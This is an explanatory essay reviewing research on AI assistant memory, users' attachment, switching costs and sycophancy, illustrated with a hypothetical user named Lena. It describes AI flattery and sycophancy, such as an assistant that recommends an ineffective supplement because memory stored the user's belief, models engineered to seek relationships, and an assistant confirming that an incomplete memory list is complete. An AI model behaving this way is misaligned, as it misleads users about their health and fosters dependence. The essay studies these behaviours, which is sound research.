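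An experiment that assigns people to different amounts of use can at least show whether use or attachment came first. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use one of four commercial assistants for social and emotional purposes for ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Over five weeks, the first group's reported attachment to the assistant rose by about 33 percentage points. The suggested activities included trying to build a friendship with the assistant, which may account for some of the rise. The study compared more use with less and did not test the effect of memory.

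Repeated conversations do not seem to make people more deferential in every respect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants talked with an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. When participants received feedback after each conversation, their reliance came to depend on how good the assistant had been. Without feedback, their reliance stayed the same, and the assistant moved their confidence towards its own position by 43 to 46 percentage points in all three groups. Lena gets very little feedback on advice about her supplement, since most migraines end whatever she takes, so months of such advice might leave her no better at judging it.

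### A trial with and without memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. In this trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people asked a language model for advice about their relationships each day for five days. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their main questions in advance.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group talked to a model that kept nothing between sessions. For the memory group, a language model wrote a cumulative summary of each participant's conversations so far, and the researchers put it into the context the next day. The survey group's model had a profile based on a questionnaire about personality, politics, recent life events and hobbies. This group helps to separate the effect of remembering someone's conversations from the effect of knowing a lot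 about them. All three groups filled in the questionnaire, which typically took 26 minutes, so answering personal questions could not by itself have made the groups differ.

The memory resembled the running summaries in commercial assistants. The instructions for writing it were to prefer detail, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue". The model then had to use this information without telling the participant that it had a summary.

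Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had an assigned topic. On the first day, participants described what they valued in a healthy relationship. On the third, they discussed what boundaries they had with someone who drained their energy, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation. Participants did not know which group they were in, but the memory group rated the assistant as more personalised than the control group did (d = 0.67). The measure d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

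Closeness to the assistant rose in all three groups, by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale. Over time, participants also found it more competent and more useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. These changes didn't require memory, since they happened in the control group too. Familiarity may not be the only cause, because the topics changed from day to day, and help with planning a conversation may be more useful than help with listing one's values.

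The table shows how the memory group differed from the control group. The researchers corrected the p-values for multiple testing on the preregistered outcomes but not on the exploratory ones.

| Outcome | Memory group minus control | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in closeness per session | +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.652, corrected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of ten | +0.12 | 0.05 | 0.668, corrected |
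| Growth in self-reported depth of conversation per session | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.288, corrected |
| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.652, corrected |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of ten | +0.48 | 0.17 | 0.027 |
| Growth in counted disclosures per session | +0.10 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| Willingness to act on advice, first session | −0.34 | −0.35 | 0.003 |
| Belief that seeking advice from AI is acceptable | −0.22 | −0.23 | 0.003 |
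| Creepiness of the assistant | −0.19 | −0.11 | 0.150 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.230 |

There was no statistically significant difference in how creepy the assistant seemed with and without memory, although a caption in the paper describes it as less creepy with memory. Memory also did not measurably weaken people's confidence that they could solve their own problems, one of the harms that critics of reliance worry about.

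### Uses for a paperclip

At the end of the fifth session, participants took a test of over-reliance that was unrelated to relationships. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, expecting ten cents for each physically possible use and two dollars more if every use on the list was possible. They could also open a window of suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, and they were the same for everyone. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how many of the impossible suggestions each person copied.

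The memory group copied hardly any more of these suggestions than the control group. The task shows whether trust built in one setting carries over to another, but the suggestions contained nothing personal, so it did not test whether Lena would accept bad advice because it referred to her own history. A few of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. For example, a steel paperclip can replace a compass needle if someone straightens and magnetises it.

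The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more from the ten plausible ones (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and about one in twenty such tests would give a p-value below 0.05 even if memory had no effect. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.90 suggestions, so the true effect could be close to zero.

These suggestions were good and people gained by taking them, so the effect, if real, isn't over-reliance. It would be more worrying if memory made people accept whatever the assistant offered. The trial found no sign of this but can't rule it out, since the corresponding interval for the impossible suggestions runs from about −0.27 to 0.51.

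### Less trust before there was anything to remember

On the first day, the memory and survey groups were both less willing than the control group to act on the assistant's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent an assistant that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the survey group's result but not the memory group's, because the memory group's model had no stored information about them yet.

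A likelier reason, given in a footnote in the paper, is that the groups' models had different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The models in both personalised groups had long instructions on tailoring replies, including that very few should be generic. They were also told to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, an instruction missing from the published control prompt. Any of these differences could have changed the advice.

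The memory and control groups had different instructions, so differences between their results can't be put down to memory alone. Comparing the memory and survey groups avoids this problem because their instructions were almost the same, but it only shows how one kind of personalisation differs from another. A cleaner trial would give every group the same instructions and leave the summary blank for some.

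The gap in willingness to act on advice did not clearly close for the memory group. The reported coefficients imply that it was still about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale on the last day. This is some evidence against the concern that people quickly become more obedient to an assistant that remembers them, though it might only mean that the personalised prompt produced worse advice.

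### More disclosures, and less comfort with people

The trial found signs that people tell an assistant more about themselves when it has memory, even though they don't have to repeat themselves. The researchers had a language model count the opinions, experiences, feelings and facts about themselves that participants shared. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Over the whole trial, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

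The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. Participants in the memory group did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. Perhaps people elaborate when an assistant returns to something from the day before, and don't notice that they are revealing more. The increase in disclosure could matter more in the long run than the paperclip result, because each disclosure can become another memory entry.

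By the end of the trial, participants overall were more comfortable seeking personal advice from the chatbot than from friends, acquaintances or experts such as therapists. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. They suggest that an assistant that recalls past conversations feels more like a person, and so can more easily replace one, whereas an assistant working from a questionnaire is recognisably a machine.

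Comfort with human advisers also fell in the control group, whose assistant recalled nothing, and this counts against the explanation. A comparison with people who talk to no chatbot would help, because five days of thinking about difficult relationships might be enough to make people less keen to ask for help.

How reassuring the null results are depends on how large an effect would need to be to matter. The researchers planned a sample large enough to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.30, so the trial could easily have missed one half that size. A small average effect could still matter if it grew over months of use, or if it fell mostly on a few vulnerable people. Even on the last day, the memory group's model had only four earlier conversations to draw on.

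Participants also came to the assistant on a schedule to discuss an assigned topic, whereas Lena comes when she can't sleep. The model used only what people had told it and had instructions not to speculate further, so the trial didn't test the effect of inferred traits. Still, an earlier four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI also found no effect of access to chat history on social and emotional health. For now, the evidence suggests that repeated use does more than memory to make people feel close to an assistant and willing to follow it, at least over days or weeks.

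### Why leaving gets harder

Dependence can also be purely practical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this material dependence, and expects it when an assistant takes over tasks such as finding information, scheduling and organising a social life. It warns that the user may come to need the service while the developer makes no matching commitment to maintain it on fair terms. If Lena plans her week, meals and job search through one assistant, she might well keep paying for it even if the developer doubled the price.

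Memory adds to this kind of dependence in a way that needs no psychological experiment to demonstrate. Economists use the term switching cost for whatever a customer loses by changing supplier. Suppose that Lena's present assistant would be worth A to her with an empty memory and a rival would be worth B. Her accumulated memory adds M to the value of the present one, and setting up the rival would cost her S in time and trouble. She gains from switching only if

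B − A > M + S

M usually grows with use. She may therefore reject a rival in the second year that she would have switched to in the first week, even if neither product has changed. Her current assistant can also get somewhat worse or more expensive before leaving is worthwhile.

An assistant's memory helps users but also makes it harder for them to leave, so it is difficult to tell a satisfied user from a trapped one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) examines whether people who use a single assistant have picked the best one for them or are locked in. It distinguishes having tried a second assistant from regularly taking tasks to it. This distinction is especially useful for assistants with memory, because someone who tries a rival for an afternoon is comparing an assistant that has months of her history with one that has none.

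For many users, M may be small. Lena could retype her five entries in a minute, and most entries in real files are preferences and projects that could be explained again just as quickly. But people can only retype what they know is there, and since ChatGPT saves most entries unprompted, a user who leaves may not know what her old assistant was using. She might discover the gap only when the new one suggested prawns. Long conversations would take more effort to replace. If Lena spent several nights working through her reasons for staying in her job, the new assistant would need much more than the entry saying that she is thinking of leaving the job.

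Leaving would be harder still if she had stopped keeping track of such things herself. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) calls this learned dependence and proposes that it is affected by how an assistant presents its memory. An assistant could remind Lena what she decided in May and why, and offer another way of looking at it, so that she would have to think about the decision again. If it only recommended what she always chooses, she would have less reason to remember or reconsider anything. The paper predicts that the first approach leads to less dependence, particularly among people who start out confident in their own abilities, and that the advantage shrinks under extreme time pressure. These predictions still need testing. The DeepMind trial's null result on self-confidence doesn't resolve them, because its questions were about solving problems, not remembering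 things.

### Moving memory to another assistant

In 2026, companies began offering tools that reduce the loss. If an import tool recovers a share r of what the old memory was worth, the condition for switching becomes

B − A > (1 − r)M + S

With a perfect import, r would be 1, and Lena could choose between the assistants on their other merits.

To use Anthropic's tool, the user pastes a prompt into her old assistant, as she does with the Google tool that copies a summary into Gemini. Under Anthropic's prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the old assistant must list every stored entry with its date, in the user's own words where possible, covering personal details, projects, preferences and any corrections she has made to its behaviour. It must not summarise or omit anything, and it must confirm that the list is complete.

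That confirmation is less reliable than it appears. A model's answer can include only what is in its context or what it can search for, so it may describe the list as complete when the software has not retrieved the rest. The quality of the import depends on a product whose owner has no particular reason to help.

Besides the summary, Google offers a fuller method. According to its *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can export their chat history from ChatGPT or Claude as a file and upload it to Gemini, which may take up to a day. This should preserve more of the thinking Lena did about her job at night than a list of entries would. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, reported in March that only prompts and responses carried over, not project files, attachments or AI-generated images. Citing Bloomberg, it added that the tools were not available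 in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

Importing memories into a new assistant can also import mistakes. The sample file in Google's launch demonstration is labelled "a durable synthesis" of a person's stored memories, and Gaertner points out that software, not a person, assembled it from remarks made over months of chats. If Lena's old assistant had recorded that her supplement cures her migraines, the new one would receive the claim as part of her history. If it received only a summary, it would not have the conversation in which she had merely said that she thought so. Importing also leaves the original in place, so unless she deletes it, two companies will have a record of her separation.

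There is little evidence yet on whether being able to import saved memory makes people more likely to switch assistants. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls moving saved context the main challenge, which suggests that memory matters to some users. But the reasons it gives for leaving ChatGPT are Claude's coding abilities and OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense, and people with such reasons might have left anyway. A study could offer the import tool to a random half of the people who sign up for a new assistant, then count how many in each half have moved their everyday tasks to it three months later. If the numbers were about the same, either the import had recovered too little of the old memory to matter, or memory had not been keeping people with their old assistant.

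## Being remembered and becoming attached

Someone who has grown fond of an assistant may stay with it even if she could move her whole history to a rival. Memory might contribute to that fondness. When the assistant brings up something she told it last week, she may take this as a sign of attention. People often confide in someone who seems to know them, so she tells it more. The assistant stores some of what she says, so it has more to bring up next time. After a few months, she has had many conversations with this assistant and none with an equally capable rival.

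Lena's attachment to her assistant might start when it asks whether she has slept any better since last week. She answers, then tells it about her separation. In April it asks how her search for a flat is going, and by summer it has stored more of the story than most of her friends have heard.

Each step is plausible, but the combined effect of several steps can be very small. Suppose being recalled makes people feel known, feeling known makes them confide, and confiding makes them attached. If raising each of these by one standard deviation raises the next by 0.3, which is a respectable effect in psychology, then the effect of recall on attachment is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Hardly any study could detect an effect that small.

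The loop could make up for this, since confiding also leads to more recall. If each round of confiding produces another round g times as large, the total is

first round × (1 + g + g² + …) = first round × 1/(1 − g)

With g at 0.1, the loop adds about a ninth to the first round's effect, and with g at 0.9, it multiplies that effect by ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same loop could produce almost no attachment or a great deal of it.

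### Four weeks with memory on or off

Commercial assistants usually combine memory with warmth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,026 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model with or without access to that person's earlier chats, to emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and to one of five levels of what they call relationship-seeking behaviour in the model.

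A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have had experiences, tells the user about itself and acts as though it cares how things turn out. The researchers controlled this behavior by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They multiplied the vector by a factor λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model warmer, negative values made it cold and formal, and zero left it unchanged.

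Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked models with written instructions to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's scores moved by less than a quarter of a point in similar tests, even at stronger settings than the trial used.

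Kirk and colleagues report that 83.6% of participants perceived their model as personalised when it had access to earlier chats, compared with 33.0% when it did not. So if memory had little effect, it wasn't because participants failed to notice it. The table compares the effects of memory with those of warmth, which are measured as the difference between all the models with a positive λ and all those with a negative one. Scores are on scales from 0 to 100 unless marked as standard deviations (SD).

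| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Memory minus no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 | No detectable effect |
| Engaging | +5.44 | No detectable effect |
| Helpful | +0.22, not significant | No detectable effect |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD | No detectable effect |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD, not significant | No detectable effect |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +2.98 |
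| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | +4.53 |

The main measure of attachment was separation distress, which the researchers approximated by asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Warmth raised separation distress by 6.04 points, the feeling of being understood by 10.34, reliance by 2.71 and comfort with sharing personal information by 2.47. Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of the relationship over time but had no detectable effect on most measures. Similarly, memory did not make people feel closer to the assistant in the DeepMind trial.

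Like the DeepMind trial, this one could have missed small effects. The 95% confidence interval for memory's effect on the friend scale ran from 0.47 to 5.50, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. If the intervals for the attachment measures were about as wide, the trial could easily have missed a two-point rise in sadness at parting but would almost certainly have detected a ten-point rise.

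The comparison in the table also makes warmth look a little more influential than it would be in practice. The researchers engineered both ends of the warmth scale, and the warm and cold models were on average 1.5 units of λ apart. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.27. A company deciding how friendly to make its assistant is choosing between settings much closer together than the trial's extremes, whereas it can simply switch memory on or off. Still, warmth affected nearly everything except helpfulness and health, and memory's effects were not as broad.

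Warmth even made people feel remembered. Participants rated the warm models as 8.93 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when the models had no access to earlier chats. When surveys find that people are more attached to assistants that "know" them, some of those people may therefore be responding to a friendly manner rather than to the assistant's memory.

Memory changed how people saw the AI. Because the trial measured sixteen outcomes, the evidence for an effect on perceived consciousness (p = 0.003) is firmer than the evidence for an effect on perceived friendship (p = 0.020). On average, participants still saw the AI as a tool. Perhaps a system that mentions an earlier conversation seems to have existed continuously since then, which would suggest a mind without making the system more likeable. The trial didn't test this explanation.

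### What a month of contact did by itself

Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.92 points a week across all kinds of model. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Sadness rose faster with warmer models, even though people got used to them. The warmer models' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth.

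People may not report their feelings accurately, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 against 35.9).

Some of this was surely politeness, since people also say please and thank you to chatbots. A second group of 1,506 people, who had talked to an AI only once, a month earlier, provides a rough baseline. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month of conversations as in this second group, which implies that roughly 28% of the second group said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the extra contact may not explain the entire difference.

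The researchers borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to repeat it. In 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting, measured by separation distress, rose. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. With both a warm model and emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trends, so someone who liked the AI slightly less and missed it slightly more is counted the same as someone in real difficulty. The researchers tested three hypotheses about how warmth and topic affect this pattern, but none about memory.

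Like the DeepMind participants, these people talked on a schedule about assigned subjects, and none had years of history with the model.

### Does being remembered make people open up?

The chain also assumes that people tell more to someone who will remember what they say. But people sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never see him again, and a chatbot that forgets might also make them more open. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested this with 127 people in the United States, who each had two chats of about four minutes with a chatbot, on separate days.

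Half of the participants talked to a chatbot presented as a "friendly stranger", which said it would forget the conversation and so remain free of judgement. The others talked to a "friendly companion", which promised to remember and get to know them, and which displayed the first day's conversation above the second day's. In one session the chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other about books, sport, music and cooking. The chatbot asked everyone the same questions, and a language model wrote only the short acknowledgements between questions. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a chatbot promising to remember far more than the effect of it using what it remembers.

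When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.96 out of 7) than with the companion (5.20). When it asked about hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly on either day, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77). One participant explained that easy topics such as books and music had made the chatbot familiar before it asked about anything painful.

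The groups had only about thirty people each, and several of the many comparisons had p-values not far below 0.05, so some of these results may be due to chance. The two chatbots also differed in more than memory, since one called itself a stranger and the other a companion. After the first session, when the companion had nothing to recall, people who started with hobbies wanted to continue with it more than with the stranger.

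People wrote an average of 71 words to the companion, the chatbot that promised to remember, and 84 to the stranger. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what the chain predicts. The DeepMind trial, however, found that the number of disclosures grew slightly faster with memory. Both results could be true, because a promise to remember may make people cautious when a subject is sensitive and the chatbot is new to them, while a reference to yesterday's conversation may invite them to continue it. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot that referred to users' past remarks was more engaging but raised more privacy concerns.

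People may need little encouragement to share personal information with an assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with doing so averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all conditions, while the other attachment measures averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. If Lena is willing to discuss her separation with an assistant that forgets everything, memory can't make her much more open.

### Caring and clumsy recall

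Interviews give a fuller picture than average likeability ratings of what it is like to have a companion remember something. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was pleased when her companion asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another described a role-play character who silently put her hand in his pocket, as he had done before. A third said that when a character remembers without prompting, "It feels like he is a real person."

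All three liked continuity, and in the first two cases the companion showed it without saying it remembered anything. The same users also had many complaints. A companion asked the jasmine user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user asked for something iced on a hot day and got a reminder not to have cold drinks. In one role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a fear of thunder.

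In these cases, the software remembered correctly but used the memory at the wrong time. Other complaints were about assistants having a fixed idea of the user. One user said that her companion still thought she was "very guarded" however openly she talked, and another said that his treated him as introverted in every situation. A friend who did this would seem inattentive, even with a perfect memory. People were also annoyed when an assistant failed to use information they had given it on purpose, so recalling less would not solve the problem.

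This suggests one reason memory might have so little effect on average. If a model makes a well-judged reference to a user's past chats on Monday and a tactless one on Wednesday, the two could cancel out in the user's ratings at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

Guo and colleagues turned the complaints into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model must check that it is still true, that the user has not ruled the subject out, that using it would help, that this is the right moment, and that the reply doesn't infer more than the memory states. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. In one scenario, a user has finished a dreaded exam and wants to celebrate. With ordinary instructions, a model suggested putting aside "the exam, the sleeplessness"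 and the fear of failing, which reminded the user of all three. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a good meal or an undemanding film.

The researchers compared 400 pairs of replies from five models. Two AI judges preferred Reconsider more often than the ordinary instructions, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. But the judges often disagreed and seemed to favour models from their own companies. No users took part, so the test can't show that anyone would feel more cared for.

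### What users' own accounts can show

Interviews are good at revealing possible mechanisms. They can bring up details that a trial's designers wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as the jasmine, and distinctions that a 0-to-100 scale can't capture, such as that between continuing a shared activity and reciting a fact. But an interviewee can't say how attached she would have become to the same companion without memory, because she never used that version. Guo and colleagues' participants were also committed users, one of whom had been attached to the same character for six or seven years, so their experiences may not be common even among companion users.

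Selection is a larger problem in studies of online posts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' relationships with AI. The researchers began with almost 900,000 posts, searched for words connected with subjects such as attachment, distress and overuse, and had a language model judge which posts were probably by someone aged 13 to 17. They did not verify anyone's age. The instructions for choosing quotations gave priority to dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping. The collection therefore consists of troubled accounts by design, and counting them cannot show how many teenagers are in trouble.

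The accounts still help show where memory fits in. Namvarpour and colleagues propose that an AI relationship feels mutual when the companion responds to what the user has just said, carries something over from earlier conversations, and seems to be somebody. Memory supplies the second of these. Many of the accounts concern the other two, or the fact that the chatbot was there at once and did not judge. Guilt toward a chatbot doesn't require stored memory. Some characters acted upset when the user said she would be away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real."

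Users' own memories also played a part. One user described recalling an event and being unsure whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Lena will remember her conversations even if the assistant stores nothing, so a shared past can still exist for her. This is a reason to expect an assistant without memory to produce some attachment, and in the trials it did.

### When the companion changes

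If a shared past makes a companion hard to replace, we would expect people to grieve when they lose it. They do, though the best-documented cases involve a different kind of loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for ChatGPT and the companionship app Replika, comparing the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

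In February 2023 Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play from its companions, after the Italian data protection authority had raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost the feature too, and some felt romantically rejected. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT after announcing it, and many users found it colder than GPT-4o, the model they were used to.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts about loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Boles reports De Freitas's caution that these are linguistic markers, not clinical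 assessments.

The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the reaction. But the percentages are of posts, not people, and someone who has just lost a companion may post every day, while users who are content with an app may never write about it. Negative posts after an update can also be about missing features or worse answers. De Freitas expects heavy users on Reddit to react more strongly than the average person.

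Both updates changed how the chatbot behaved, and users can grieve such a change even when no stored information is lost. Namvarpour and colleagues found the same in teenagers' reports. One user wanted a character back with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. A new model could make a companion seem like a different person even when the account and the whole conversation history were intact, so an accurate record of the past was not enough to preserve the relationship if the companion no longer sounded the same.

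The record of past conversations matters to some people. INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, describes a study of people whose AI relationships had ended through updates, platform changes or the deletion of a character, which some experienced much like a romantic breakup. Some kept screenshots or exported their whole chat history, as others keep love letters, and a few felt that the files preserved their partner's "existence". People keep love letters after accepting that the relationship is over, but someone who thinks her partner exists in the files may hope to load them into another model.

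To find out how much of the loss is due to memory, researchers would have to compare people whose companion forgot them but kept its manner with people whose companion remembered them but changed its manner. Companies sometimes make one of these changes by accident. Making them deliberately would be hard to justify when people are already attached, but a trial could make them with participants who had used a companion for only a few weeks as part of the study.

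Outages cause distress too. One account in the teenagers' study describes a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. The companion would be back with its memories, so this person was reacting to the loss of access. In the terms used here, that is closer to dependence than to grief, although the person may well have felt both.

### Allegations in court

Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits against AI companies that followed the deaths of young users. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory, which accumulated intimate details about their son, was one of several features designed to make users psychologically dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

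A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove, and they have every reason to list each feature that might have contributed. Besides memory, this complaint names human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. A court could find the company liable for the combination without deciding what memory added, so even a verdict for the parents might leave that question open. The trials don't refute the allegation either. They involved adults in general, in conditions chosen to keep them safe, and can't show what happened to one boy over several months.

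### Whether it is attachment

Psychologists who follow John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, usually look for four signs of attachment. A person seeks to be near the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, explores more confidently knowing it is there, and protests at separation. The figure also has to be a particular individual that others can't simply replace.

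There is evidence for some of these signs of attachment. Teenagers turn to AI companions when upset, and participants in the four-week trial were sadder about parting as the end approached. One teenager reported that practising romantic conversations with an AI gave him the confidence to tell his crush he liked him, which somewhat resembles a child exploring a room because a parent is in it. Users who say their companion has become "someone else" treat it as an individual. But most of the measurements are brief and self-reported, and mild sadness at the end of a pleasant routine, which people can also feel when a television series ends, is much weaker than an infant's distress.

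Researchers disagree about what to call the bond between users and AI companions. Namvarpour and colleagues describe one group that treats it as parasocial, like the one-sided closeness viewers feel to a presenter who doesn't know them. Others reply that a companion, unlike a presenter, can answer users and recall what they told it. Memory therefore makes the parasocial label fit less well, even if it doesn't strengthen the bond. A third group studies the bond's effects without trying to classify it.

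"Attachment" fits better than "addiction". A larger dose of a drug typically produces more dependence, but in the four-week trial, attachment peaked with a moderately warm model, and people resisted the warmest one. Addicts also continue despite harm, but the trial found no general harm to health, only no benefit. However, people who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely danger is that time with AI displaces better things, such as sleep and friends.

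De Freitas does speak of attachment, which he considers "not problematic per se". He argues that a bond can give people a sense of security but leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. That seems right whatever we call the bond. Lena could be hurt by an update to her assistant even if no psychologist would call her attached to it.

### Weak averages and strong cases

Trials find that memory does little to increase people's attachment to an assistant, yet some users say memory is what makes their companion real. One explanation is that these users are mistaken about the cause of their attachment. Warm models seem personalised even without access to earlier chats, so a devoted user could credit memory for an attachment that came from the model's warmth and months of conversation.

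The effect of memory might also be concentrated in a few people. Before the four-week trial, 4% of participants already used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. If memory raised their sadness at parting by 30 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 1.2 points, which the trial could easily have missed. The loop described earlier would produce such a pattern, because it can turn small differences in how people respond into large differences in how attached they become. Someone with a full life may confide a little, get a pleasant reply and stop there, while someone with nobody else to talk to may confide more after each reply.

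The trial offers some support for this, but it is limited. Heavy users of AI scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and 19.9 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. These are differences between kinds of people, and heavy users scored higher whichever model they had. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether particular groups responded more strongly to the combination of a warm model and emotional topics, and none was significant after correction. If vulnerability worked as the loop suggests, at least some of these tests might have shown it, although a month may be too short and such tests need very large samples. The tests examined warmth and topic rather than memory, so it remains unclear whether memory affects some people more than others.

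Participants who had worse social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, but they expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future.

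## How stored beliefs make an assistant agree with its user

People who confide in an assistant also tell it what they think about their health, their work and the people they live with. If the software stores those opinions and favours them in later answers, users will hear their own views repeated by a source that seems independent. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, can occur without memory, and models have long deferred to opinions that users state in the same message. With memory, an assistant can also defer to an opinion that the user gave months ago and hasn't repeated.

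### How a correction gets lost

Lena tells her assistant that her herbal supplement cures her migraines. The assistant replies that trials of the supplement found no benefit, and that migraines usually end by themselves within a few days. Lena says she trusts her own experience. The memory software records the exchange as "Lena believes that a herbal supplement cures her migraines". The entry is accurate, but it leaves out the assistant's reply because the software extracts only facts about Lena.

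In June her migraines become more frequent, and she asks how people can best prevent them, without mentioning the supplement. The software finds the entry because it is about migraines and adds it to the context with her question. Without memory, the model would have described preventive medicines and suggested seeing a doctor. Instead, it starts with the supplement, "since it already works well for you", and mentions the doctor in its last line. This happens even though someone checking her memory file would find no errors.

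The entry could have this effect if the model treats it as reliable evidence that the supplement works for migraines, or as a guide to the kind of answer Lena would like. A model that had received the whole February conversation would have seen the correction along with the belief.

### Memory against the full conversation

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared those two situations with a benchmark called MIST. MIST starts from 598 multiple-choice questions, 398 on science and medicine and 200 on everyday moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a mistaken belief that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a "user" asserted the belief and an "assistant" kindly corrected it. In one conversation, a busy mother thinks she can put off changing a nappy as long as the baby isn't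 crying.

The model under test then answered the original question. It received the question alone, after the full conversation, or with whatever a memory system had extracted from that conversation. The three memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, are products that developers add to their own applications. The study did not test the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Its main measure is

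sycophancy = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

Here y⁰ is the model's answer to the question alone, ŷ is the correct answer, y is the model's answer with the conversation or memories added, and y* is the wrong answer that the user's belief implies. Sycophancy is the share of the questions the model answers correctly without context for which it gives the user's wrong answer once context is added. If a model gets 190 of 200 questions right by itself and then gives the user's wrong answer to 78 of those, its sycophancy is 78/190, or 41%.

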